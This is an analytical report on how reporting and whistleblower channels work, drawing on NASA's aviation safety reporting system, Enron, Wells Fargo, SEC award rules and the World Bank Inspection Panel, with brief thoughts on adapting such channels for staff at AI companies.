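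The system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and had received over 2.3 million by April 2026, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Wiles's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* cites a 2025 federal notice that put the yearly figure at 100,000. In February 2026, a quieter month, the system received 8,846 reports, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots and only 266 from controllers. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, or one for every 246 reports. In the system's first three months, it issued 130, or one for every 11 reports. The rate may have fallen because pilots now report many more small slips, or because analysts have become more selective.

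### What the reporter gets in return

Two rules protect the first officer from the FAA. The first, section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations (*Aviation Safety Reporting Program*), forbids the FAA to use reports sent to NASA, or information derived from them, in any enforcement action, except for information about accidents or criminal offences.

The second rule matters if the FAA learns of her mistake in some other way, for instance from radar. The agency may then still find that she broke a regulation. But under the 2021 circular it will neither fine her nor suspend her certificate if all of these conditions hold:

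1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a criminal offence, an accident, or an action under section 44709 of title 49 of the US Code that discloses a lack of qualification or competence.
3. No earlier FAA enforcement action has found her to have committed a violation in the five years before the incident.
4. She proves that she completed a written report and delivered or mailed it to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she became aware of it or should have done.

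She can use the stamped strip to prove she met the last condition. A separate programme covers controllers. Both rules restrain only the FAA, so if her airline wants to punish her, she depends on NASA having removed her name.

The FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, tried to end the waiver in 1979. He argued that NASA had shown it could keep names secret, so people who reported errors no longer needed immunity as well. If a suspension costs a pilot $20,000 in pay and the FAA has a 10% chance of hearing of the error from someone else, staying silent costs the pilot $2,000 on average. With the waiver, reporting the error reduces that expected cost to zero. Under Bond's plan, it would have stayed at $2,000 whether or not the pilot reported.

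Bond complained that the waiver let violators escape punishment. In 1976 and 1977 the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, while immunity blocked another 116. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation, which was not necessarily a problem for a system meant to collect reports of small errors. Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the agency did not check with NASA within the 45 days allowed. He found faults in the FAA's own equipment or procedures in another 40%.

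After protests from pilots, controllers and Congress, Bond accepted what Eisenbraun calls an apparent compromise. The present waiver is narrower than the original, which covered everyone involved in an incident once anyone had reported it. People also report for reasons other than self-protection. Connell estimated that about 42% of reports did not involve broken rules.

### Committees inside the airlines

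Many pilots can also report through their own company under an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), an agreement between an airline, the FAA and usually a union. A committee with one representative of each reviews every report. Pilots refused to trust the FAA in 1975, but under an ASAP it agrees in advance not to act on apparent violations in reports the committee accepts. Accepted reports also cannot be the basis for discipline. The committee rejects reports that involve crime, drugs, alcohol or intentional falsification, among other things.

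The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) requires the company, union and FAA representatives to reach a consensus that each can accept, even if none thinks it ideal. If they cannot agree about a possible violation, the FAA representative decides whether to accept the report. The three have different interests, so a company that wanted to dismiss a complaint about tired crews would have to persuade the representative of those crews' union.

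Unlike NASA's analysts, the committee can investigate the event, interview people and have a pilot retrained. It also checks each year whether its remedies worked. But when the company's own procedures are at fault, the committee can only recommend a change. If the company declines, the programme's manager must record the reason. The circular allows the manager to also serve as the company's representative on the committee, but describes this as not ideal.

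An ASAP report stays largely within the industry. The FAA pools these reports with other airlines' data, but the law protects them from public disclosure. Even the NTSB needs permission from the pool's board to see them and publish anything drawn from them. Airlines can forward copies to ASRS, so the public may still learn of the event.

### Limits of NASA's position

NASA cannot order anyone to act on its alerts, and the alerts are not formal recommendations, so each recipient decides whether to act. Even so, of the 130 alerts NASA sent in the system's first three months, 108 drew a reply and 70 led to some action.

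The recipient is often the FAA, which also pays for the system. In 1979 Bond told Congress that it would not much matter if his changes ended ASRS, because the FAA already knew about most of the problems ASRS found. Aviation groups and members of Congress defended the system then, but a funder can also gradually weaken the body that receives the reports. Connell said in 2018 that funding had been flat since 1997, although the number of reports kept breaking records. After the 2025 notice requesting comments on the programme, some pilots feared cuts, though Wiles reported an assurance that the review was routine.

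A third limit is that the number of reports can change when the number of events does not. Suppose pilots have 1,000 close calls in each of two years, and report 5% of them in the first year and 10% in the second. Reports double from 50 to 100 while the danger stays the same. ACSF (2026), a safety foundation for charter operators, similarly concludes that its members' ASAP data show where risk is concentrated, but not how much it has changed. To measure a rate, someone has to count the events independently of the people who report them, as investigators did after the next disaster near Washington.

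### The warnings before January 2025

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The FAA's charts allowed helicopters to fly a route along the river below the path of aircraft landing on runway 33. A helicopter over the eastern shoreline at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below a landing aeroplane.

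NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reports how often people had described close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport.

| Reporting system | Who reports | Period | Reports of close calls | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Anyone in aviation | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Airlines' ASAPs | Pilots | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 | 17.9 |
| Controllers' voluntary programme | Controllers | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | 26 | 2.1 |
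| Mandatory reports | Controllers | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 | 8.2 |
| Army near-miss system | Army personnel | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | 0 | 0 |

Between October 2021 and December 2024, radar recorded 15,214 encounters in which an aeroplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other, or about 390 a month. Most were probably unremarkable, but in 85 of them, about 26 a year, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Nobody could have estimated either figure from the ASRS count of 33, which may also understate what pilots told NASA because its database holds only a selection of the reports.

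The content of the reports was much more useful than their number. In April 2024, nine months before the collision, a captain wrote that a helicopter had passed about 300 feet below the aeroplane as it came in to land. Air traffic control had not warned the crew, and the captain asked for better separation from helicopters on the river. Other reports described helicopters flying above their permitted altitude, including one at 800 feet where the limit was 200. Controllers wrote about the strain of handling helicopters and aeroplanes from one position. One pilot landing on runway 33 said a helicopter crew had confirmed seeing the aeroplane and then appeared to turn straight towards it.

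People did report the danger, and NASA published some of their reports. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, summarised for the Board why so little followed. The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter, and it did not use some of its radar systems to track them. Its internal guidance did not call for sharing information about hazards with outside organisations. Army helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft had been setting off collision warnings in airliners' cockpits. An informal working group had proposed changes to the helicopter route, but the FAA did not adopt them. The FAA's rules also required a yearly review of the route chart, but the agency could not show investigators that anyone had done one.

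Price also reported that air traffic staff feared retaliation for raising safety issues, almost fifty years after ASRS opened. ASRS could keep a controller's name from the FAA, but that confidentiality didn't cover complaints made openly at work, where controllers answered to FAA managers.

The NTSB included in the probable cause the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to review the available data, and its failure to act on recommendations. ASRS had bypassed the FAA's enforcement role, as intended, but it still delivered the reports to the agency that had designed the route and employed the controllers. Nothing in the findings suggests that officials buried the reports to protect themselves, and scattered data and inattention explain much of the inaction. Still, the reports called into question the decisions of the same agency that had to act on them. The FAA removed that stretch of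 the route from its charts on 14 March 2025, about six weeks after the collision.

### Adapting the system to AI

NASA runs a similar system for railways and lists healthcare, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity, but not AI, among the American fields that have built their own. An AI version could work for honest mistakes. For example, an engineer might discover that a wrong setting had left a safety monitor off all weekend. That is much like what the United crew had to report, and other companies may be using the same setting.

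The immunity would be harder to copy. It is valuable to pilots because the FAA licenses them and can suspend them. AI engineers need no licence and are more likely to fear dismissal, or a lawsuit for revealing confidential information. A regulator cannot waive either on an employer's behalf, so legislators would have to restrict employers directly by law. A regulator could still offer leniency to a company that discloses its own violation, as the FAA does for airlines, but this would give the company a reason to report without protecting the engineer.

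Removing names would also protect AI staff less than it protects airline pilots, thousands of whom write to NASA every month about similar flights. Suppose that only two of the companies training the most capable models released one in a given month, and that each has a dozen people testing for dangerous capabilities. A report about a test cut short that month could have come from any of 24 people, and a manager who recognises the test has only 12 to consider. Deleting enough detail to hide the author might leave nothing for another company to learn from. ASRS can call an airport "ZZZ" because a confusing clearance is still instructive to a reader who doesn't know where it happened.

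The most serious AI reports may not involve accidental mistakes. The tester who found that her company's model would explain how to make a poison had broken no rule, so she did not need immunity. The head of the product would be delaying her finding on purpose, which a rule like the FAA's, covering only inadvertent violations, would not excuse. The launch was nine days away, and she needed to report to someone who could stop it. An agency with NASA's powers could only have sent an alert, perhaps to the head of the product. Requiring developers to report incidents would not solve this problem if the same managers decided what counted as an incident.

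## Corporate fraud: the audit committee, the SEC and the evidence on both routes

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president at the energy trading company Enron, warned its chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Lay took her seriously and agreed to an investigation, but Enron gave the job to Vinson & Elkins, a law firm that had worked on the transactions she questioned. The firm reported on 15 October that the facts did not justify a wider inquiry. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

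Watkins had spent eight years at Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited Enron. In June 2001 she began working for Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, on a list of assets that the company might sell. Enron had insured some of these against a fall in value with entities called Raptors, which belonged to a partnership that Fastow ran. The Raptors relied on Enron's own shares to pay any claim. If an investment worth $100 million fell to $60 million, the Raptor would owe Enron $40 million, so Enron would report no loss. But if the Raptor had only Enron shares worth $25 million, it would be $15 million short, and the $25 million it could pay would have come from Enron's shareholders. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of Enron* (2002), Watkins said that the Raptors owed Enron more than $700 million by August 2001.

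She believed that confronting Fastow or the chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, would have been "a job terminating move". When Skilling suddenly resigned on 14 August, she wrote to Lay anonymously. She soon gave her name, and Lay met her on 22 August.

Enron's treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, had complained to Skilling earlier, in March 2000. In his notes for their meeting, McMahon wrote that he had to negotiate for Enron against Fastow, his own boss, and that bonuses suffered as a result. Skilling remembered discussing only McMahon's pay. Investigators found no evidence that Skilling acted on the complaint. McMahon accepted another post in the company, and neither man told the board.

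### A review with agreed limits

According to the congressman who chaired the hearing, Watkins urged Lay to keep both Vinson & Elkins and Andersen out of any review. Enron's general counsel, James Derrick, told a committee of Enron directors under William Powers that he and Lay chose Vinson & Elkins because it knew the transactions and could work quickly. He said they had both recognised the drawback of this choice. The committee's report on the collapse appears in Baird and Picker's *Enron* (2002), a set of law school readings.

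Derrick and the firm agreed that the review would look only for new facts that might justify a fuller investigation. It would not question Andersen's accounting advice or examine every transaction in detail. The lawyers interviewed Watkins, eight other Enron officers (six of them executive vice presidents or higher) and two Andersen partners. They spoke to no former employees.

Watkins had heard a rumour that Skilling had promised Fastow's partnership it would never lose money on a deal with Enron. Andersen told the lawyers that such a promise would change the accounting. According to the lawyers' letter, which is also among Baird and Picker's readings, they asked Fastow about the alleged promise and he adamantly denied it. Fastow later pleaded guilty to fraud and testified in 2006 that he had received such assurances. Skilling denied giving them.

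The lawyers found the accounting "creative and aggressive" but reported that nobody they spoke to thought it technically wrong. They also found that Enron had generally followed its procedures for approving deals with Fastow's partnerships. Powers's committee later identified at least 13 transactions in which Enron's negotiators reported to Fastow, which the procedures were supposed to prevent. Some approval forms came with the boxes already ticked.

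Powers's committee concluded that the scope and method of the law firm's review had largely predetermined its result. The committee reached this conclusion without investigating the firm's work, which was outside its mandate. But it had found the most serious problems only by examining individual transactions with accountants' help, and Enron had ruled out both steps for the firm's review.

Watkins kept her job and moved to human resources after asking Lay for a transfer away from Fastow. She testified that Fastow had wanted Enron to dismiss her and seize her computer, according to Fox News' *Enron Whistleblower Testifies Before House Panel*. Max Hendrick, a Vinson & Elkins partner who worked on the review, told a court in 2006 that it had found no evidence that Enron sought to retaliate, as Graczyk reported in *Outside law firm probed complaints*. Both accounts may be true, since Fastow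 could have wanted a dismissal that Enron never attempted. But two days after Watkins met Lay, another lawyer at the firm had told Enron in an email, which Congress later released, that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers.

### What section 301 changed

Enron's board already had an audit committee of outside directors. Its chairman, Robert Jaedicke, heard about Watkins's concerns from the lawyers who had just found that the concerns needed no further investigation. The rest of the committee heard the same in early October.

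Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, partly in response to Enron. Section 301 applies to companies listed on US stock exchanges. It requires each company's audit committee to set up procedures for two things:

1. receiving, keeping and dealing with complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls or auditing;
2. letting employees submit concerns about questionable accounting or auditing confidentially and anonymously.

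Members of the audit committee must be independent directors, who may not take consulting or other fees from the company beyond their pay as directors. The committee appoints and oversees the auditor. It can hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must pay for them.

Under these rules, Watkins could have written to Jaedicke's committee, and the committee could have hired lawyers who had never worked for Fastow's partnerships. Derrick would have had no authority to limit what the lawyers examined. Second Sight had no such protection against limits on its work when it reviewed Horizon for the Post Office.

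Independent directors can still have a conflict of interest. Enron's board had waived its code of ethics so that Fastow could run the partnerships, and the audit committee's yearly reviews of the resulting deals reportedly lasted ten to fifteen minutes. If the committee had taken up Watkins's complaint, it would have been investigating its own supervision. It would also have depended on what others told it. On 5 February 2001, Andersen partners discussed among themselves serious concerns about the partnerships. Two of them met the audit committee a week later, but Powers's committee found no evidence that they raised these concerns, even in a session without Enron's managers.

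Section 301 also leaves each committee to design its own procedures, and it covers only complaints about accounting and auditing. It does not cover a tester's report that her company's model explains how to make a poison. If the company is private, it has no duty under section 301.

### Wells Fargo's ethics line

An audit committee is made up of part-time directors who cannot staff a hotline. Usually an outside contractor takes the call, compliance staff sort it, and human resources handles anything that looks like a personnel matter. Because reports pass through these intermediaries, they may never reach the committee, even when the law names it as the independent recipient.

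Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, had both an ethics line and an audit committee subject to section 301. Its branch staff had to meet steep sales targets, and many did so by opening accounts customers had not asked for. In September 2016, regulators and the city of Los Angeles announced penalties of $185 million over as many as two million such accounts, an estimate the bank later raised to 3.5 million. By the time of the announcement, the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over five years for improper sales.

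That month, several former employees told CNNMoney that the bank had dismissed them after they reported the practice. One of them, Bill Bado, a banker in Pennsylvania, had refused to open false accounts. In September 2013 he called the ethics line and emailed human resources. Eight days after the email, the bank dismissed him for lateness. A former human resources official told CNNMoney that the bank watched people who had called the line until it found a small fault to justify dismissing them.

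In April 2017 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which investigates retaliation claims for the Department of Labor, supported one such complaint. It ordered the bank to reinstate a former branch manager in the Los Angeles area and pay him about $5.4 million. He had reported suspected fraud to his superiors and the ethics line, and had lost his job in 2010. The bank said it would contest the order. That same month, lawyers for the bank's independent directors said they had not identified a pattern of retaliation, but their review was limited and still under way. The individual cases therefore show that calling the line could be dangerous, but they don't show how often callers faced retaliation.

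Reports also reached an external regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Its 2017 review of its own work at Wells Fargo found that its examiners had known in January 2010 of roughly 700 whistleblower complaints about staff gaming the sales incentives. The examiners asked Carrie Tolstedt, the executive who ran the branches and whose sales targets were the subject of the complaints. She answered that the number was high because the bank encouraged valid complaints and then dealt with them. The review found no evidence that the examiners had tested her explanation.

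### Paying people to report to the SEC

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave employees a financial reason to report outside the company. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law, must pay an award to an eligible person who voluntarily provides original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. The award is 10 to 30% of the money collected and comes from a fund that violators pay into, so the company cannot withhold it.

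In Tirole's model, a supervisor can hide evidence, so the principal has to offer the supervisor more for reporting it than those who profit from silence would pay to keep it hidden. Under Dodd-Frank, the government makes that offer to people at every level of the company.

The programme could have discouraged internal reporting, because the SEC rewards original information and a second person with the same information may get nothing. An employee who waited for her company to investigate would risk losing an award to someone who reached the SEC first. The SEC's 120-day rule removes that risk. Suppose an analyst reports a fraud to her audit committee on 1 March, and a colleague reports the same facts to the SEC on 1 April. If she gives the SEC her information by 29 June, it treats her as having reported on 1 March, ahead of her colleague. If the company investigates and passes its findings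 to the SEC in the meantime, she can get credit for those too.

Another 120-day provision applies to intermediaries such as compliance officers, internal auditors and directors, who generally cannot claim an award for reporting fraud they learn of through their work. One exception lets them claim an award if they report the information to the audit committee or certain senior officers and then wait at least 120 days before going to the SEC. A compliance officer whose warning is ignored can therefore seek an award from the SEC, which gives her superiors a reason to respond.

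Using the company's channel can raise a whistleblower's award percentage, although the SEC does not require it. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists three factors that can lower an award: unreasonable delay, involvement in the misconduct and interference with an internal reporting system. The SEC cut eight awards for delay in fiscal year 2025.

| Fiscal year (to 30 September) | Tips | Awards | People receiving awards | SEC enforcement actions |
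|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million | 47 | 583 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | $60 million | 48 | 456 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | $158 million | 65 | 348 |

Most of these figures come from the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). The number of recipients in 2024 comes from Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026), written for a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

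The SEC's tip totals are a poor guide to how many people come forward. Two individuals sent more than 14,000 of the tips in 2024 and about 12,000 in 2025. Excluding theirs, tips rose from roughly 10,000 to 15,000, an increase of about half, compared with about an eighth when theirs are included. Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, reported that whistleblowers' lawyers attribute a surge in tips to artificial intelligence. However, the SEC's total fell slightly in 2026.

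Few people who send tips to the SEC are paid. In 2025 the agency granted awards to 48 people and denied 275 other applicants. One successful applicant received nothing because the SEC had collected no money in the case. Awards also depend on the SEC bringing cases, and its enforcement actions fell by 56% between 2023 and 2026. Because awards usually come years after the tip, this decline could reduce payments for some time, even though they rose in 2026.

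### Protected by one law but not the other

The 120-day rule protects the priority of an employee's report but not her job. Two statutes protect her from retaliation. Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected fraud to a supervisor, to someone in the company with authority to investigate, to a federal agency or to Congress. An employee must first complain to the Department of Labor, within 180 days. Dodd-Frank lets her go directly to federal court, generally within six years, and doubles any back pay. An employee who lost $150,000 in wages could recover that amount under Sarbanes-Oxley or $300,000 under Dodd-Frank, along with other relief.

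In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously limited Dodd-Frank's stronger protection to people who report to the SEC, because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the agency. Digital Realty, a property company, had dismissed Paul Somers, a vice president, after he reported suspected securities violations to senior managers. He had not told the SEC, so his Dodd-Frank claim failed, and he had missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint.

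This works against the 120-day rule. The analyst who reports to her audit committee on 1 March and plans to contact the SEC in June has no Dodd-Frank protection if the company dismisses her in April. She can still use section 806 if she files a complaint within 180 days. For both laws to protect her, she must write to the SEC before the retaliation begins, and she may not be able to predict when that will be.

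In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an employee suing under section 806 does not have to prove that the employer acted with retaliatory intent. Trevor Murray wrote research for clients of the bank UBS and had to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that leaders of the bank's trading desk were pressing him to slant it. UBS dismissed him in 2012, and he sued. A jury found for him, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial court had not required him to prove such intent. Under the Supreme Court's ruling, an employee must show that the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

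Under this test, a bank that dismisses someone for lateness eight days after a call to its ethics line would have to show convincingly that it dismisses equally late people who never call. The employee would not have to find out what the manager was thinking. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends the same two steps for laws covering AI companies. In Murray's own case, the appeals court threw out his verdict again in February 2025, thirteen years after he lost his job, this time over the wording of a jury instruction, and ordered a new trial.

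### Who finds fraud, and what hotlines do

Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004 (*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, 2010). They started from securities lawsuits, kept companies with more than $750 million in assets, and searched the public record to find who first exposed each case. Employees accounted for 17%, the largest share of any group outside the companies' own management. Auditors accounted for 10% and the SEC for 7%.

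They then tested whether financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. In health care, employees can often sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act and keep part of what it recovers, because the government pays so many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. This is consistent with rewards encouraging reports, but it is only a correlation. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, and a nurse or billing clerk may see more of a fraud than a factory worker does.

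In 82% of the cases where the researchers could identify the employee who came forward, the employee said they had been dismissed, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. This rate covers people who publicly exposed large frauds, so it is weak evidence about what happens to someone who quietly queries an invoice. The sample also excludes undetected frauds. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, a later study by the same researchers, estimates that only about a third of corporate fraud normally comes to light. It uses the collapse of Andersen, which forced the firm's clients to find new auditors who examined the books afresh.

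Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied records of more than a million internal reports that employees at roughly a thousand listed US companies had made through a large hotline provider. Companies with one standard deviation more use of their system had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits over the following three years and paid about 20% less in settlements.

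The researchers controlled for differences such as company size, but hotline use was not randomly assigned. A well-run company may have both employees who trust the hotline and managers who break fewer laws. If so, persuading employees at a badly run company to call more often would not by itself prevent lawsuits. The finding still undermines the common view that many calls are a sign of trouble. On this evidence, a director should worry at least as much about a hotline that receives no calls as about one that receives many.

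The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, asks its members every two years about frauds they have investigated. Its 2024 edition covered 1,921 cases from 138 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of them, and internal audit uncovered 14%. Slightly more than half of the tips came from employees, and many of the others came from customers and suppliers. Organisations with a hotline had a median loss about half that of organisations without one. This too is only a correlation, because organisations with hotlines probably have other controls as well. Members also choose which case to describe, so the survey is not a random sample even of detected fraud.

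People cite these surveys in arguments about AI, sometimes changing what the figures mean. Ganz and Koch, citing a 2018 law review article, write that whistleblower protections surface 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. These numbers closely match the association's 2016 edition, in which tips uncovered 39.1% of frauds and internal audit 16.5%. But the survey measured how organisations discovered fraud, not whether laws protecting employees increased the number of tips. A tip can also come from someone who needed no protection, such as a customer who noticed a wrong bill.

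### Two figures from the AI debate

Advocates of better reporting channels at AI companies often cite the SEC's finding that about three quarters of whistleblower award recipients had first raised their concerns internally. In the SEC's reports of the early 2020s, this figure covered only recipients who were current or former employees. It also included those who had not reported internally but understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew of the problem. The SEC's report for 2025 no longer gives the figure.

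Even a precise 75% could not show whether internal channels work. Suppose that 1,000 employees discover fraud, of whom 950 tell their company and 50 go directly to the SEC. If the companies deal properly with 800 of the 950 complaints and the other 150 employees then go to the SEC, the SEC hears from 200 people, 75% of whom reported internally first. The result is the same if the companies ignore all 950 complaints, 800 employees give up, and 150 go to the SEC. If award recipients resemble the people who report to the SEC, the figure would therefore be 75% whether companies dealt properly with 84% of internal complaints or none.

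The figure suggests that many employees who report to the SEC told their employer first, so companies often have a chance to act before the government learns of the problem. It does not cover what happened to those employees between the two reports.

Raising concerns internally may increase the risk of retaliation, but the other figure cannot show that it does. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), from a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, cites research by Kohn and colleagues that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. AIWI adds that raising concerns internally may increase the risk.

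Suppose that 95 people report misconduct internally and 5 report it externally, and that each group faces a 20% risk of retaliation. Employers then retaliate against 19 internal reporters and one external reporter. Both groups face the same risk, but internal reporters make up 95% of the retaliation cases because they made 95% of the reports.

More generally, let *s* be the share of people who report internally, and let *q*ᵢ and *q*ₑ be the risks of retaliation for internal and external reporters. The internal share of retaliation cases is

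*s q*ᵢ / (*s q*ᵢ + (1 − *s*) *q*ₑ)

If that share is 90%, then

*q*ᵢ / *q*ₑ = 9(1 − *s*) / *s*

If *s* were 95%, internal reporting would be about half as risky as external reporting. At 90% the risks would be equal, and at 75% internal reporting would be three times as risky. At 50%, the share among Beri and Baker's famous cases, it would be nine times as risky, but most ordinary workplace complaints stay inside the organisation. We can't tell from the 90% figure which route is riskier without knowing *s* for the same population that produced the retaliation cases.

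Legal cases are also an imperfect count of retaliation because they leave out people who settle before filing, who cannot afford a lawyer, or whose report no law covers. The Institute of Business Ethics' 46% figure is a better measure because it is the proportion of all those who had raised a concern who suffered for it, but it does not compare the two routes. A useful comparison would follow people with similar complaints and jobs, some of whom reported internally and some externally, and none of the studies described here does that.

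### Inside first, or straight outside

One reason to report internally first is speed. A company can correct an account or postpone a launch in a day, while a government investigation can take years. The company also has the documents and the people who understand them. But it will act only if the report reaches someone who wants to act. Lay had more than three months between Watkins's first letter and Enron's bankruptcy, and he waited about half of that time for a review that could not examine the accounting.

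Reporters also make mistakes, which a company may be able to correct before they hurt anyone. Watkins was right about several important problems but had some of the underlying facts wrong. But a confidential tip to a regulator doesn't accuse anyone in public either, and an internal reviewer may treat a reporter's errors as a reason to dismiss the rest of the report. In court, Hendrick attributed many of Watkins's concerns to office gossip and footnotes in Enron's financial reports.

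Another reason to report outside the company is that an internal report can alert the people it accuses. Vinson & Elkins gave Watkins's letters to Andersen in September 2001, and Andersen's Houston office began destroying Enron documents in October. An SEC inquiry seems to have prompted the destruction, so her letters may have done no harm, but the episode shows that an implicated firm may destroy records once it expects an investigation. An audit committee with its own lawyers could secure the records before questioning anyone, but the person reporting cannot make sure that it will.

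The risk of retaliation gives people another reason to avoid internal channels, since an employer cannot punish someone for a report it does not know about. The SEC also accepts anonymous claims for awards if a lawyer submits them. But the employer may still work out who reported during the investigation, because the documents the SEC requests can point to the source.

AIWI quotes advice from the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, to avoid internal channels in general, especially if the company's legal department handles reports. Company lawyers must act in the company's interest and don't have to pass a complaint to the government. This is a strong reason not to let the legal department control the channel, but a weaker reason to avoid internal reporting altogether. Ganz and Koch recommend an anonymous internal channel that is independent of executives and lawyers,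 preferably under the board, with an option to report directly to the board. Wells Fargo's experience suggests asking who handles a report before the directors see it.

An employee who reports fraud at a listed company can write to the audit committee and the SEC on the same day. This preserves her priority over later whistleblowers at the SEC, brings her under both anti-retaliation laws and still gives the company a chance to act. She gives up some secrecy, because managers who learn of the internal report will readily suspect her if the SEC then contacts the company.

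The tester with the poisonous model may not have that option. The SEC could act if her company had misled investors about its safety tests, but a dangerous product is not in itself a securities violation. A proposed federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is meant to cover safety concerns that existing statutes miss, but Congress had not enacted it when AIWI wrote in January 2026.

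## The World Bank: complaints from affected communities to the board

The World Bank lends governments money for roads, dams and power lines. Families who lose land to these projects do not work for the Bank, so staff hotlines and laws against dismissal do not help them. Since 1993 they have been able to complain to the Inspection Panel, whose three members investigate the Bank and report to its board, made up of executive directors who represent the member countries. This gives families a route to the board that avoids the managers who prepared the loan.

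Before the Panel existed, these families had no neutral party to complain to. The borrowing government wanted the project and had often taken the land itself. The Bank has immunity from most lawsuits, so local courts could do little about its role. Bank staff advanced by getting loans approved, and in 1992 an internal review led by Willi Wapenhans, a Bank vice president, criticised this "approval culture". An official who took up a village's complaint risked delaying a loan that his managers would judge him on.

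### The Narmada dam

In the 1980s the Bank agreed to help pay for the Sardar Sarovar dam on the Narmada River in western India. The reservoir would flood villages in three states. Residents and their supporters formed the Narmada Bachao Andolan (Save the Narmada Movement), which protested in India and lobbied abroad. In 1991 the Bank's president appointed Bradford Morse, a former head of the United Nations Development Programme, to lead an independent review.

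Morse's team reported in June 1992 that the Bank had not followed its own policies on resettlement and the environment, and advised it to step back from the project. The directors voted that autumn to keep lending under conditions, and India gave up the rest of the loan in 1993. Protesters had been making much the same case for years, but it got a serious hearing only when an outsider with access to the Bank's files made it. The president had been free not to appoint an outside reviewer, and villagers elsewhere had no right to a review of their own project.

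The World Bank's directors created the Inspection Panel in September 1993 so that affected people could ask for an investigation. Hearings in the US Congress had helped build support for it, according to Bank Information Center's *The World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability*. Management and several member states never fully accepted the Panel, according to Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), an article by a campaigner who wrote his doctorate on the Panel.

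### From the village to the board

Suppose contractors building a Bank-financed road have taken fields from thirty families without paying for them. The current rules, set out in a World Bank resolution (2025), require a complaint to come from at least two people with a common concern. The families generally have until 15 months after the loan closes to complain. They can do so through a local representative, who must show written authority. They must claim that the Bank broke its own policies and that this has seriously harmed them or is likely to. A complaint about the government alone does not qualify, so the families would argue that the Bank failed to check whether the government had paid.

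The families must have taken the problem to Bank management first. This sends the complaint to a conflicted intermediary, but they can still go to the Panel if management's answer is unsatisfactory. They can ask the Panel to keep their names secret. Their complaint is then confidential but not anonymous, because the Panel has to know who they are to check that they qualify. Managers may still recognise them, because they have already written to management about the same fields.

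Management has 21 business days to send the Panel evidence that it followed Bank policy, that it intends to, or that the borrower is to blame. Management may not discuss the complaint separately with the directors, so it cannot give them its own version first. The Panel then has 21 business days to decide whether the complaint is eligible and to recommend for or against an investigation.

The board also has a conflict of interest, because one of its directors represents the government that is building the road. The resolution therefore requires the directors to authorise any investigation the Panel recommends, without judging the merits. They may discuss only six technical conditions, such as whether the complaint arrived in time. The government still has some control, because the Panel needs its consent to inspect the road.

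Before the investigation starts, the Bank's Dispute Resolution Service offers mediation to the families and the government. The two sides have up to 30 business days to decide. Mediation may last a year, or 18 months if both agree, and a settlement closes the case without a ruling on whether the Bank broke its policies. If the talks fail after the full 18 months, the Panel begins its investigation about 21 months after the families complained, not counting the time the directors take. The resolution sets no fixed deadline for the investigation.

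Panel members may see all relevant Bank records and question any staff member who has information. Second Sight had no such right at the Post Office. The Panel measures harm against what would have happened without the project. For example, if a family would have earned $1,000 a year without a new road, expected to earn $1,500 with it, and now earns $1,100, it has suffered no harm under this test.

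Management has six weeks from receiving the findings to propose an action plan, and it must consult the families on the plan. The Panel can tell the directors whether that consultation was adequate, but it cannot recommend remedies. Once the directors approve the plan, management monitors its own progress, although the directors can ask the Panel or the Bank's internal auditors to check it. The complaint can reach the board over management's objections, but the families depend on management for any remedy.

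### Careers before and after the Panel

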